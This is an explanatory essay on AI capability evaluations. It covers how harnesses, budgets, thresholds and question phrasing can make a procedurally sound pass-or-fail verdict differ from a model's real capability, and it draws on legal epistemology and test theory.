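# Evaluation Results and True Model Capability: How They Differ and Whether to Report Both

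## What a capability evaluation measures and how it reaches a verdict

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as repairing faulty software or answering graduate-level science questions, and scores the results. Many evaluators also compare the score with a threshold, a minimum they chose before the test, and announce a verdict of pass or fail.

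Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, note that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy. Whether a developer adds safeguards or holds back a model's release may depend on whether it concludes that the model can do something dangerous.

An evaluator can follow every rule of a test and still reach the wrong verdict about the model. The reasons lie in the steps between the model and the verdict.

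### From the model to the verdict

Before the test, the evaluator fixes a *protocol*: the tasks, the instructions and tools given to the model, the software around it, the budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold. Under official guidance, the evaluator decides what the test should measure before fixing any of these. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, has evaluators define their objectives, then run the test, then analyse and report the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, follows much the same order up to running the test.

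Each task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Many evaluators take their tasks from a benchmark, a ready-made collection that others can also use to test models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), for example, describes a set of 82 tasks drawn from 29 existing benchmarks, filtered for difficulty and audited for errors. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends starting a project with only 20 to 50 simple tasks. It also recommends tasks for which two experts, working independently, would agree on whether an attempt had succeeded.

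The evaluator then places the model in a *harness*, also called a scaffold. A language model only generates text, so it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The harness is the software that reads the model's output, runs the commands in it and returns the results, repeating this until the task ends. Its design also determines what stays in the model's input when the record of the work grows too long, whether a failed command gets another try, and when the run stops. Engineers call a model and its harness together an agent, and Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both.

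Work of this kind could go on indefinitely, so the protocol sets a budget in time, money or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* puts the limits in the task instruction, for example one hour, one processor, 2 GB of memory and 10 GB of storage. It typically sets the time limit at 1.2 times what the fastest leading model needed, so a slower model may run out of time on a task it would have finished. Token limits have a similar effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when it raised the limit from one million to ten million tokens.

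A model's results also vary from run to run, so the protocol has to state how many attempts each task gets and how to combine their results. The method of combining them can change the score considerably. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent. Over three attempts, the chance that all succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Pass^3 is appropriate for a customer service agent, which has to work every time, and pass@3 for a coding model whose user can check several proposed solutions and needs only one that works.

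Evaluators then score the outputs. A program can check some of them, for instance by running repaired software against a set of tests. Others need a human judge or a second language model with a written marking scheme. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary digital work, has 77 tasks, and a judging model marks several components of each. A task counts as passed if the weighted total reaches 85% and no component scores below 3. If a timeout or crash interrupts an attempt, the evaluators discard it and rerun the task until an attempt finishes cleanly. Another team might reasonably count a timeout as a failure, and would report lower scores for the same work.

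Once every task has a result, the evaluator computes the *score*, which in the simplest case is the share of tasks solved. For n tasks with results x₁ to xₙ, each either 1 or 0, the score is

s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and the *verdict* is a pass if s is at least t, the threshold, and a fail otherwise. This last step adds no information about the model and throws some away. With a threshold of 50%, a model that scores 51% and a model that scores 99% receive the same verdict.

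### From the score to a claim about the model

Most people who read a verdict want to know what the model will do outside the particular tasks it was tested on. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is a core part of evaluation for this reason, and distinguishes performance on a test from the capability that an evaluator infers from it. In Burden's example, an evaluator can report the percentage of mazes that a system solved, or try to establish the largest maze that it reliably solves. Replacing the mazes with easier ones raises the percentage but doesn't change the size of maze that the system can handle.

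The *target claim* is the statement about the model that readers take from a verdict, with its conditions spelled out. A fail might support the claim that this model, in this harness, with one attempt and one hour per task, solves fewer than half of these tasks, which is hardly more than a description of the test. Readers may well conclude that the model cannot do this kind of work. That conclusion is wider because it also covers other harnesses, larger budgets and users who try harder than the evaluator did. The step from the narrow claim to the wider one gets less official attention than running the test. For example, the NAAIMES guide leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

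Whether the wider claim holds depends partly on *elicitation*, the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists several techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, using a better harness, and having groups of models criticise one another's work. The gains can be large. AISI cites research that equates them to a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

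Elicitation can also mislead, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with settings that suit the test tasks and few others. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to make adjustments using only part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and to compute the reported score only on the held-out 20 to 30%. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb. For a test of 20 tasks, they would leave only four to six for the final score.

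Eliciting a model's best performance can also conflict with comparing models. Identical prompts and settings make a comparison cleaner but, as NAAIMES observes, a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt. How strictly to standardise therefore depends on the purpose of the test, and two competent evaluators with different purposes may write different protocols for the same tasks.

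### One model, two harnesses

In an invented test, a model gets one attempt at each of 20 tasks and must solve at least 50% of them to pass. One evaluator runs a model in a plain harness that she uses for every model. The model solves 8 tasks, scores 40% and fails. Another evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks, with the same budget and scoring rule, in a harness that suits the model better. This time it solves 13, scores 65% and passes. Both evaluators fixed their protocols beforehand, followed them and did the arithmetic correctly.

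*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. If an evaluator had set the pass threshold at 50%, the verdict would have depended on which harness they used.

A larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI traced much of its model GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance there to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the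 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives results for a newer OpenAI model in two harnesses. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which offers every company's models the same minimal interface, and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. The best Adapter score was 99.9%, at a lower reasoning setting. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Adapter to find out how well a model does with its own memory features, and it now publishes the two results under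 separate labels.

The labels do not always reach readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's figure came from the Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness, so part of the apparent gap between the models was due to different test conditions. TNW had printed the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

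Changing the harness can also have a smaller effect on the score than this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an experiment with three models, three harnesses and 642 software tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task itself 32%. The harness had more effect on token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that the effect depends heavily on the benchmark. It measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The values range from 0.15 on one benchmark of web tasks, with wide uncertainty, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

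Chance also affects results, especially in small tests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares changing the harness with simply rerunning the same model on the same tasks in the same harness. On a set of hard tasks, the harness change and the rerun each altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks at the median. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) is closest in size to the invented example, with 15 customer service tasks and one attempt at each. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks, while the noise from relying on a single attempt was 0.133, or two tasks.

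So some of the difference between 8 and 13 solved tasks could be luck, and a careful evaluator would repeat both runs before attributing all of it to the harness. Whether or not luck contributed, the two verdicts are compatible if the target claim names the harness and the other conditions, because they then concern two different agents. If readers take both verdicts as answers to whether the model can solve at least half of such tasks, one must be wrong, and the run records contain no mistake that would show which.

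That leaves open whether the evaluator reached each verdict properly, given the protocol and the evidence, and whether the verdict is right about the model.

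## How a verdict can be sound and still false

A verdict is *sound* if it follows from correctly applying the protocol to the evidence the evaluator gathered. It is *true* if it matches what the model can do under the conditions of the target claim. An auditor can check soundness by comparing the protocol with the run records, but she needs evidence from outside the test to check truth, because the records cover only what the model did under the conditions the evaluator chose.

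A verdict can be sound or true without being both. Suppose the invented test has 20 tasks and a pass threshold of 50%, and readers take a pass to mean that the model can solve at least half of all tasks of this kind, given a suitable harness in common use, and a fail to mean that it can't.

| | True verdict | False verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound verdict** | The model solves 16 tasks under the protocol and passes. In later tests with new tasks it again solves most of them. | The model solves 8 tasks in a plain harness and fails. In another common harness it regularly solves about 65% of such tasks. |
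| **Unsound verdict** | A faulty scoring program marks every answer correct, so the model passes. It could have solved most of the tasks anyway. | The protocol tells the evaluator to rerun crashed attempts. He counts them as failures instead, and a model that can solve most of the tasks fails. |

The pass from the faulty scoring program is true only by luck. The program would have passed any model, even one that couldn't solve a single task, so the pass isn't evidence that the model is capable. An auditor who finds the fault should withdraw the pass but not replace it with a fail, because a broken test isn't evidence of inability either.

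The false fail in the plain harness is harder to catch. The auditor finds that the tasks, budget and arithmetic are correct, and she may well get another fail if she repeats the test under the same protocol. The error shows up only when someone tests the model under other conditions.

Soundness is a modest standard because it doesn't depend on whether the protocol is good. An evaluator could test a model's hacking ability with 20 spelling questions, follow her protocol exactly, and reach a sound verdict that is worthless as evidence about hacking.

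### Error in criminal trials

Criminal courts face the same problem. An appeal court finds an error when a trial judge has broken a rule, for example by admitting evidence that the rules exclude. In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), the philosopher Larry Laudan instead uses "error" to mean convicting an innocent person or failing to convict a guilty one, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Following every rule, he writes, "is no guarantee of a correct outcome". He thinks trials that follow the rules may go wrong more often than trials that break some of them, because many rules of evidence keep useful information from the jury. Similarly, an evaluator who ignores the one-hour limit and lets a slow model finish its work makes her verdict unsound but may bring it closer to the truth.

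Laudan also separates two meanings of "guilty". A defendant is *materially* guilty if he committed the crime, and *probatorily* guilty if the prosecution has proved it to the required standard, which in criminal cases is beyond a reasonable doubt. Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, describes two matching errors, either of which can occur without the other. A jury makes a probatory error if it convicts on evidence that doesn't meet the standard, and a material error if its finding doesn't match what happened.

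An acquittal can also be sound even if the defendant is guilty. Laudan (2013) argues in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* that jurors decide only whether the prosecution has proved guilt, so an acquittal "entails nothing about whether defendant committed the crime". In *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?*, Laudan (2016) points out that an acquittal is compatible with anything from proven innocence to very likely guilt. He applies the same reasoning to the presumption of innocence, which requires jurors to accept that they have not yet seen proof of guilt, but not to believe that the defendant is innocent. An evaluator can treat a model the same way. Before the test, she has no evidence that it can do the tasks, and if it fails, she still has not shown that it can. Whether she has shown that it can't depends on how hard she tried to bring the ability out.

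A jury can follow procedure and still commit a probatory error. Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, quotes two ways Laudan thinks this happens: jurors give a piece of evidence more or less weight than it deserves, or they misunderstand how high the standard of proof is. Similarly, in an evaluation, a judging model may mark a correct answer wrong, or an evaluator may apply a 60% threshold when the protocol sets 50%. A sound verdict must be free of both these mistakes and procedural ones.

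The number of invalid verdicts is not the number of false ones. Laudan drew on a 1966 study by Kalven and Zeisel, in which judges thought about one acquittal in five was invalid, meaning the evidence had met the standard of proof and the jury had failed to see it. As Dei Vecchi notes, this figure is not the share of acquitted defendants who were guilty. Some defendants whom juries rightly acquitted on the evidence had still committed the crime.

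Trials also separate the charge, which defines what the defendant is supposed to have done, from the standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence has to be. Many evaluations merge the two. In the 20-task test, the 50% threshold defines both the claim, that the model can solve at least half of such tasks, and the evidence required for it, that the model solved at least half of these 20. This is a weak standard of proof. If the tasks are a random sample and the results are independent, a model that solves 40% of such tasks in the long run has a 24% chance of passing, and one that solves 60% has a 13% chance of failing.

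An evaluator who wanted a standard closer to proof beyond a reasonable doubt could keep the same claim and require 14 solved tasks. The weaker model would then pass less than 1% of the time, but the stronger one would fail 75% of the time. All the verdicts would still be sound, but if the two kinds of model were equally common, the share of false verdicts would double from about 19% to about 38%. Laudan held that a standard of proof only distributes errors between the two sides. Pardo replies that raising it above the balance of probabilities can also increase the total number of errors, and the 20-task example shows such an increase.

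### Where the comparison with a trial breaks down

A crime is a past event, and nothing in the trial can change whether the defendant committed it. A capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it.

Material guilt is therefore a fact before anyone sets the rules of evidence, since the man either took the money or didn't. But whether a model can repair a piece of software has no definite answer until someone specifies the tools, the time and the number of attempts. So a fail can be true of one target claim and false of another, as with the two harnesses of the 20-task test.

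The difference also helps the evaluator, who can run the model again with new tasks, another harness or a larger budget and see whether the verdict still holds. A court can't repeat the crime, so estimates of how often courts err are uncertain. In a comment below his 2013 essay, Laudan reports that none of perhaps fifteen studies put the rate of false convictions above 5%, and warns that even rough estimates are precarious. His later estimate that 75 to 80% of acquittals at trial are false has drawn heavy criticism. It relies partly on assuming that prosecutors take only strong cases to trial, and Dei Vecchi objects that a prosecutor's confidence doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

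American law makes the problem worse by allowing appeals against convictions but not acquittals, so false acquittals escape review, as Laudan observes. Evaluators have no such rule, but they can produce the same imbalance by choosing which results to recheck, because a developer has less reason to look for faults behind a score it likes. OpenAI, for example, traced the faults in the ARC-AGI-3 harness after its own model scored poorly in it.

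A trial also has two sides. Pardo describes American trials as contests between explanations, in which the defence can raise a reasonable doubt with a plausible story even if the prosecution's is better. When one team runs an evaluation alone, nobody is assigned to argue that the model failed because the harness lost the model's notes.

Finally, juries have a latitude in choosing a verdict that evaluators lack. According to Pardo, if an American case gets as far as a jury verdict, the evidence generally permits either outcome. In an evaluation, the score and the threshold leave only one sound verdict. Evaluators have latitude earlier, when they write the protocol, so two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model and both verdicts could be sound.

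### Soundness, reliability and validity

Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), a report on a workshop about measuring AI, describes the "jingle fallacy", the mistake of equating two unrelated ideas because they share a name. People can easily make this mistake with "sound" and "valid", because logicians, engineers and psychologists use the words to mean different things.

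In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. A sound argument therefore can't have a false conclusion, whereas a sound verdict can be false. The reason becomes clear when one writes out the argument behind a fail:

1. The model solved 8 of the 20 tasks under the protocol.
2. The protocol prescribes a fail for any model that solves fewer than 10.
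3. So the result is a fail.

If the evaluator made no mistakes, this argument is sound in the logician's sense too, but its conclusion covers only the test result. Concluding that the model can't solve at least half of such tasks in any suitable harness requires the further premise that a model with that ability would have solved at least 10 of these tasks in this harness. The longer argument is still valid, but its extra premise may be false, and an evaluator can't make it true by following the protocol carefully.

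*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) uses "sound" in nearly the sense that applies to verdicts. It proposes a neutral system for deciding whether an AI agent has done a job before money changes hands. The system is sound if no financially significant settlement rests on evidence below an agreed grade of admissibility. A decision could meet this condition and still be wrong, for instance if a properly certified receipt contained a mistake.

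*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests, splits an observed score X into a "true score" T and an error E that is unrelated to it:

X = T + E

Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Suppose the true scores of the models in a comparison have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On a 20-task test with independent results, the score of a model of middling ability varies by luck alone with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so reliability is about 0.76. With 200 tasks, the standard deviation due to luck falls to about 3.5 points and reliability rises to about 0.97.

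The name "true score" is misleading, because T is the average a model would get over endless repetitions of the same test with the same harness and budget. A model has one true score in the plain harness and another in the better one, and a highly reliable test can measure the lower one precisely. If OpenAI had rerun its model many times in the ARC-AGI-3 harness that discarded the model's reasoning, the average would have been a more precise measure of performance under that handicap. High reliability makes a verdict less subject to luck but doesn't remove the effect of the harness.

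### Two accounts of a valid test

In measurement theory, validity concerns the link between a score and what people want to learn from it. Theorists disagree about whether validity is a property of the test or of how people interpret its scores.

The American psychologist Samuel Messick, in his chapter *Validity* (1989), took the second view, that validity is a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. An arithmetic test may be good evidence of whether a pupil can do fractions but poor evidence of whether she would make a good engineer, so it makes little sense to call the test valid without naming a purpose.

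Michael Kane turned this into a working procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Test users state each inference between the performance and the final decision, then look for evidence for each. In the 20-task test, the first inference is from the raw outputs to a score of 8 out of 20, and it relies on the scoring rule. The second generalises from these 20 tasks to all tasks of the kind, under the same conditions. The third extrapolates from the test conditions to the conditions of the target claim. The last is from that claim to a decision, such as releasing the model without extra safeguards. The false fail in the plain harness is an error of extrapolation, because the evaluator assumed that a model that falls short in one harness would fall short in the others.

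Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the whole approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Validity is then a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence about it. Validation is the activity of gathering that evidence, and it can be done well or badly. Messick and Kane hold that new evidence against an interpretation lowers the interpretation's validity, whereas Borsboom and his colleagues hold that such evidence changes people's opinion of the test but not the test's validity.

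Their account explains why a correlation isn't enough. A language model's release date correlates with its ability to write software, because newer models are generally better, but nobody would call the date a measurement of that ability. The account also requires that the attribute exist, a condition that is harder to meet for AI than it may seem. At the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, participants had almost no agreement on what "reasoning" means for an AI system or whether it is a real property of such systems. If it isn't, no test of reasoning is valid in Borsboom's sense, however well its scores predict other results. Kane's procedure still works in that case if the evaluator chooses a more modest interpretation, for example that the score predicts how many problems of a certain type the model will solve. That makes it the more practical account for most evaluations, but an interpretation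 can count as well supported even when nobody knows what produces the scores.

A valid test can produce a false verdict on either account of validity. Suppose an evaluator has checked her test on 100 models by giving each a long series of further trials in several harnesses, and has found the verdict right for 95 of them. On Messick and Kane's account, her interpretation of the scores is highly valid because it has strong support. Five of the verdicts were still false, and a reader can't tell from a new verdict alone whether it is false too.

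A valid test can still give a wrong result in a single case, because validity describes how a test works or how well an interpretation holds up in general. On the causal account, a test of software repair is valid if the ability exists and models with more of it score higher for that reason. The ability need not be the only cause of the scores. A clinical thermometer responds to body temperature but still gives a low reading for a feverish patient who has just drunk iced water. A harness can likewise hold down a model's score, and so can bad luck. A model with a long-run success rate of 60% will fail the 20-task test by chance about one time in eight.

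### Whether a good enough protocol would close the gap

One might object that a verdict can be sound but false only if the protocol is bad. With several hundred tasks, a generous budget and a harness that suited the model, the model would not have wrongly failed. On this view, a sufficiently good protocol is by definition one whose sound verdicts are true.

The objection is correct that better protocols make false verdicts rarer. With 200 tasks and the same 50% threshold, a model that solves 60% of such tasks in the long run would fail only about 0.2% of the time. Trying several harnesses would remove another source of error.

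If a sufficiently good protocol means one whose sound verdicts are always true, then it closes the gap by definition, but nobody can use that definition. To find out whether a protocol was good enough, an evaluator would first need to know whether its verdicts were true, which is what she ran the test to learn. Pardo distinguishes two senses of "prove". In one sense, people can only prove what is true. In the sense courts use, a party has proved a fact once it has met the burden of proof, and the law then treats the fact as true, although it may be false. Courts need this second sense because they have to decide cases without an independent way to know what happened, and evaluators are in much the same position when they announce a verdict.

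An evaluator can instead define a good protocol by features she can check beforehand, such as the number of tasks, the size of the budget and the harnesses to try. She can apply that definition, but it no longer guarantees a true verdict, because a model may fail for a reason that isn't on the list. ARC-AGI-3's designers had a reason for using a consistent official harness, but two of its settings still lowered the score of OpenAI's model.

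Defining a capability as whatever the test measures would also close the gap. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued more generally in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. Applied to evaluations, his view makes every sound verdict true. It also means that Claude Opus 4.5's scores in the standardised harness and in Claude Code measure two different capabilities, and that neither can be used to correct the other. OpenAI's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 would likewise measure a different capability from the official score, so it would be no evidence that the official harness had understated the model's capability.

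A verdict about the capability that one protocol defines has limited use, because developers and regulators rarely care about that capability. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what users could do with it, and users will bring their own harnesses and budgets. The company has to infer this from the test, and its conclusion can be false.

An evaluator can close the gap by claiming no more than a description of the test, which leaves almost nothing to be wrong about. But the company then has to make the inference itself, which is what it needed help with.

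## What it means to say that a model can do something

A verdict about what a model can do can be false only if it gets some fact about the model wrong. That fact is hard to specify because an evaluator observes only what the model does under particular conditions.

Cognitive scientists, who have a similar problem with people and animals, distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, how a subject expresses it on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to false-belief tests, in which the subject must predict what a person with outdated information will do, such as where she will look for keys that someone has moved. A base model, trained only to continue text, may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. An evaluator who scored only the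 written answers would miss that competence.

Philosophers and test theorists define a model's underlying capability differently, so the same model can have a capability under one definition and lack it under another.

### Succeeding when it tries

Since at least the early twentieth century, some philosophers have analysed ability with a conditional: a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the idea to AI. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Their full definition amounts to this:

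A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the tasks that make up X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

Carro and colleagues cite this account in their framework for capability evaluations.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the definition with a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might judge one vase correctly by luck, so they require reliable success. He might fail in a badly lit room, although the lighting has no effect on his skill, so they require only that he succeed in some set of conditions. He might also have memorised the label of every vase in the test. He would then succeed reliably by recognising the vases rather than detecting forgeries, and the clause about trying is meant to exclude this case.

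For a language model, the background conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the harness. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model, so the two harnesses in the invented 20-task test are two sets of conditions for one model. The model's result in the better harness is enough to show that it has the capability, if solving 65% of the tasks counts as reliable. Harding and Sharadin make an exception for very complex harnesses, such as those that chain many model calls together, which they would treat as creating a new model.

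### What counts as trying

Here, a model is "trying" to do X if that description predicts its outputs better than other descriptions do when the evaluator changes the input. The model doesn't need to have intentions. Under Harding and Sharadin's proposed behavioural test, the output of a model that is trying to do X should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't.

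Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model can also answer 57 without adding. If the prompt also told it to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it wouldn't change when the numbers did. If the prompt instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the answer might happen to be 57 but would probably change when the prompt was reworded.

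Researchers have used the same method on real models. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples the researchers wrote to make those rules give the wrong answer.

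To apply this definition, the evaluator runs many tasks under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that don't count as attempts under a test she fixed in advance. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining tasks in any one set of conditions, it has the capability. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 20 tasks and solves 7 of the other 8. Its ordinary score is 35%, but its score on the tasks it attempted is about 88%. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs. In this example, the 8 tasks the model attempted may have been the easy ones.

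This separation also helps explain what training and prompting do. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models much less likely to attempt tasks such as writing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually doesn't change what would happen if the model did try, partly because a little further training or an unusual prompt easily undoes its effect. In prompting, adding worked examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of succeeding when it tries.

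### Objections to the conditional analysis

Suppose training worked so well that a model never attempted hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so under the conditional analysis it would still have the ability, even though intuitively the training has removed it. Philosophers raised the same objection to the original analysis, using cases of people who are unable to try.

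Harding and Sharadin suggest repairing the account by requiring that some action be available to the model such that, if it tried that action, it would normally end up doing X. They propose to measure an action's availability by the probability that the model performs it. This gives the intuitive answer about the perfectly trained model, but it makes the account depend partly on the model's *propensity*, meaning how often it does something when it is free to do it or not. That is a drawback because the clause about trying was useful for keeping propensity separate from ability.

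A perfect content filter is an easier case. If separate software blocks every harmful output before the user sees it, the model keeps its general ability, but the product with the filter lacks it. An evaluator can report both facts if she says which is about the model and which is about the product.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a more basic complaint, that the conditional analysis doesn't match any useful sense of "can". In his example, two people can each do something that would amount to saving a group of miners, but neither has the option of choosing to save them. The conditional analysis implies that one of them can save the miners and the other can't, but Schwarz sees no useful difference between them. He thinks analyses that require a high rate of success have the same problem.

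For an evaluator, though, there may well be a useful difference. A correct software repair is among the possible outputs of almost any language model, but a user who doesn't know the repair needs a model whose attempts produce it. So Schwarz's objection may show that the analysis is wrong about the English word "can" without making it less useful for testing models.

Under this definition, it is also much easier to show that a model can do X than to show that it can't. One set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it can, but failures don't rule out success under conditions nobody has tried. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, an evaluator concludes that a model lacks a capability if no set of conditions works, but in practice the evaluator can check only some of them.

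The behavioural test doesn't suit every capability. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. The test also can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs, as understanding a text and tracking which words tend to occur together might. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may then have to examine the network's internal computations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider current methods of doing this too fragile and argue that researchers should ground them in behaviour.

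Some scientists trust behaviour less than this and propose that it is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature justifies the inference, a rule that Rushing (2024) examines in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. The rule is strongest against claims that a model reasons or deceives. It is much weaker against the claim that a model will repair a certain kind of software, because that claim is itself about behaviour.

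### True scores and latent abilities

Test theorists describe the fact behind a verdict with a number. In classical test theory that number is the true score. For a single task i, the theory's equation is

Xᵢ = Tᵢ + Eᵢ

and the capability is the average of the Tᵢ over all tasks of the kind. The theory assumes that the errors average zero. It also counts every task equally, so a model that solves the ten easiest tasks in a test and a model that solves the ten hardest get the same score.

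*Item response theory* takes difficulty into account. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and in a common version the probability that the model solves the task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a, the task's discrimination, measures how sharply it separates abler models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 will solve about 88% of tasks with a difficulty of −1 and about 27% of tasks with a difficulty of 2. With a threshold of 50%, it would pass the first test and fail the second. Classical test theory would assign it two different true scores, whereas item response theory explains both results with one ability.

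This approach requires stronger assumptions. Evaluators have to estimate task difficulties beforehand, usually from other models' results, and the simple version places every task on a single difficulty scale. If one model is good at arithmetic and bad at spelling, and another is the reverse, a single number describes neither well.

### Errors that do not average out

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that nearly all AI evaluations assume classical test theory without saying so, because they report an average. They also think that both theories, which psychologists developed for people, misdescribe how AI systems go wrong. A pupil who misreads a question today may read it correctly tomorrow, so treating her mistakes as random is fairly reasonable. A model's mistakes depend systematically on the phrasing of the question, the sampling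 settings and the text that came before. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each:

Xᵢ = Tᵢ + s(phrasing) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + Eᵢ

Rerunning the test reduces only the random error E. If each question has only one phrasing, the effect of phrasing remains no matter how many times the evaluator reruns the test. Adding questions may not remove that effect either, because the same people usually write all of them in a similar style.

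To see how large the effect could be, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The eight tasks included picking the word that rhymes with another and deciding whether an argument is valid. For each question, they compared the model's success rate on the original wording with its average over 20 other phrasings.

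The two results differed by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated one Llama model's score and overstated the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model, so no single correction would have fixed all the scores. Results on individual questions were even less stable. The result for one phrasing differed from the question's mean by an average of 10 to 50 points, depending on the model and task.

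Some rankings also changed. On a task about causal judgement, the smallest Gemma model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it when Jo and Wilson averaged over phrasings. In a smaller trial with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, scores shifted by roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. These shifts are still large enough to move a score near a threshold to the other side of it, but neither trial shows how sensitive the strongest current models are to phrasing.

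Jo and Wilson then estimated capability from the same kind of data under four theories. Classical test theory and item response theory produced mostly the same ranking of models, but differed on how far apart the models were and what equal scores meant. For example, one Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at recognising whether words belonged to a category. Its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because that test's questions were easier.

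The other two theories estimate separate skills. A *cognitive diagnostic model* lists the skills that each question needs and infers which of them a model has mastered. A *Bayesian network* also allows some skills to depend on others. The models did badly at recommending films, and the cognitive diagnostic model could attribute this only to weak social reasoning. Jo and Wilson built a Bayesian network for the same answers and included world knowledge as a further skill. It attributed much of the failure to a lack of that knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

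Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of these theories is correct. They propose that evaluators use an "Evaluation Card" to state which one they assume. Their own correction for phrasing assumes that the effects of phrasing average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, so it treats a model's capability as its average performance across those phrasings. Harding and Sharadin instead look for the conditions in which the model does best.

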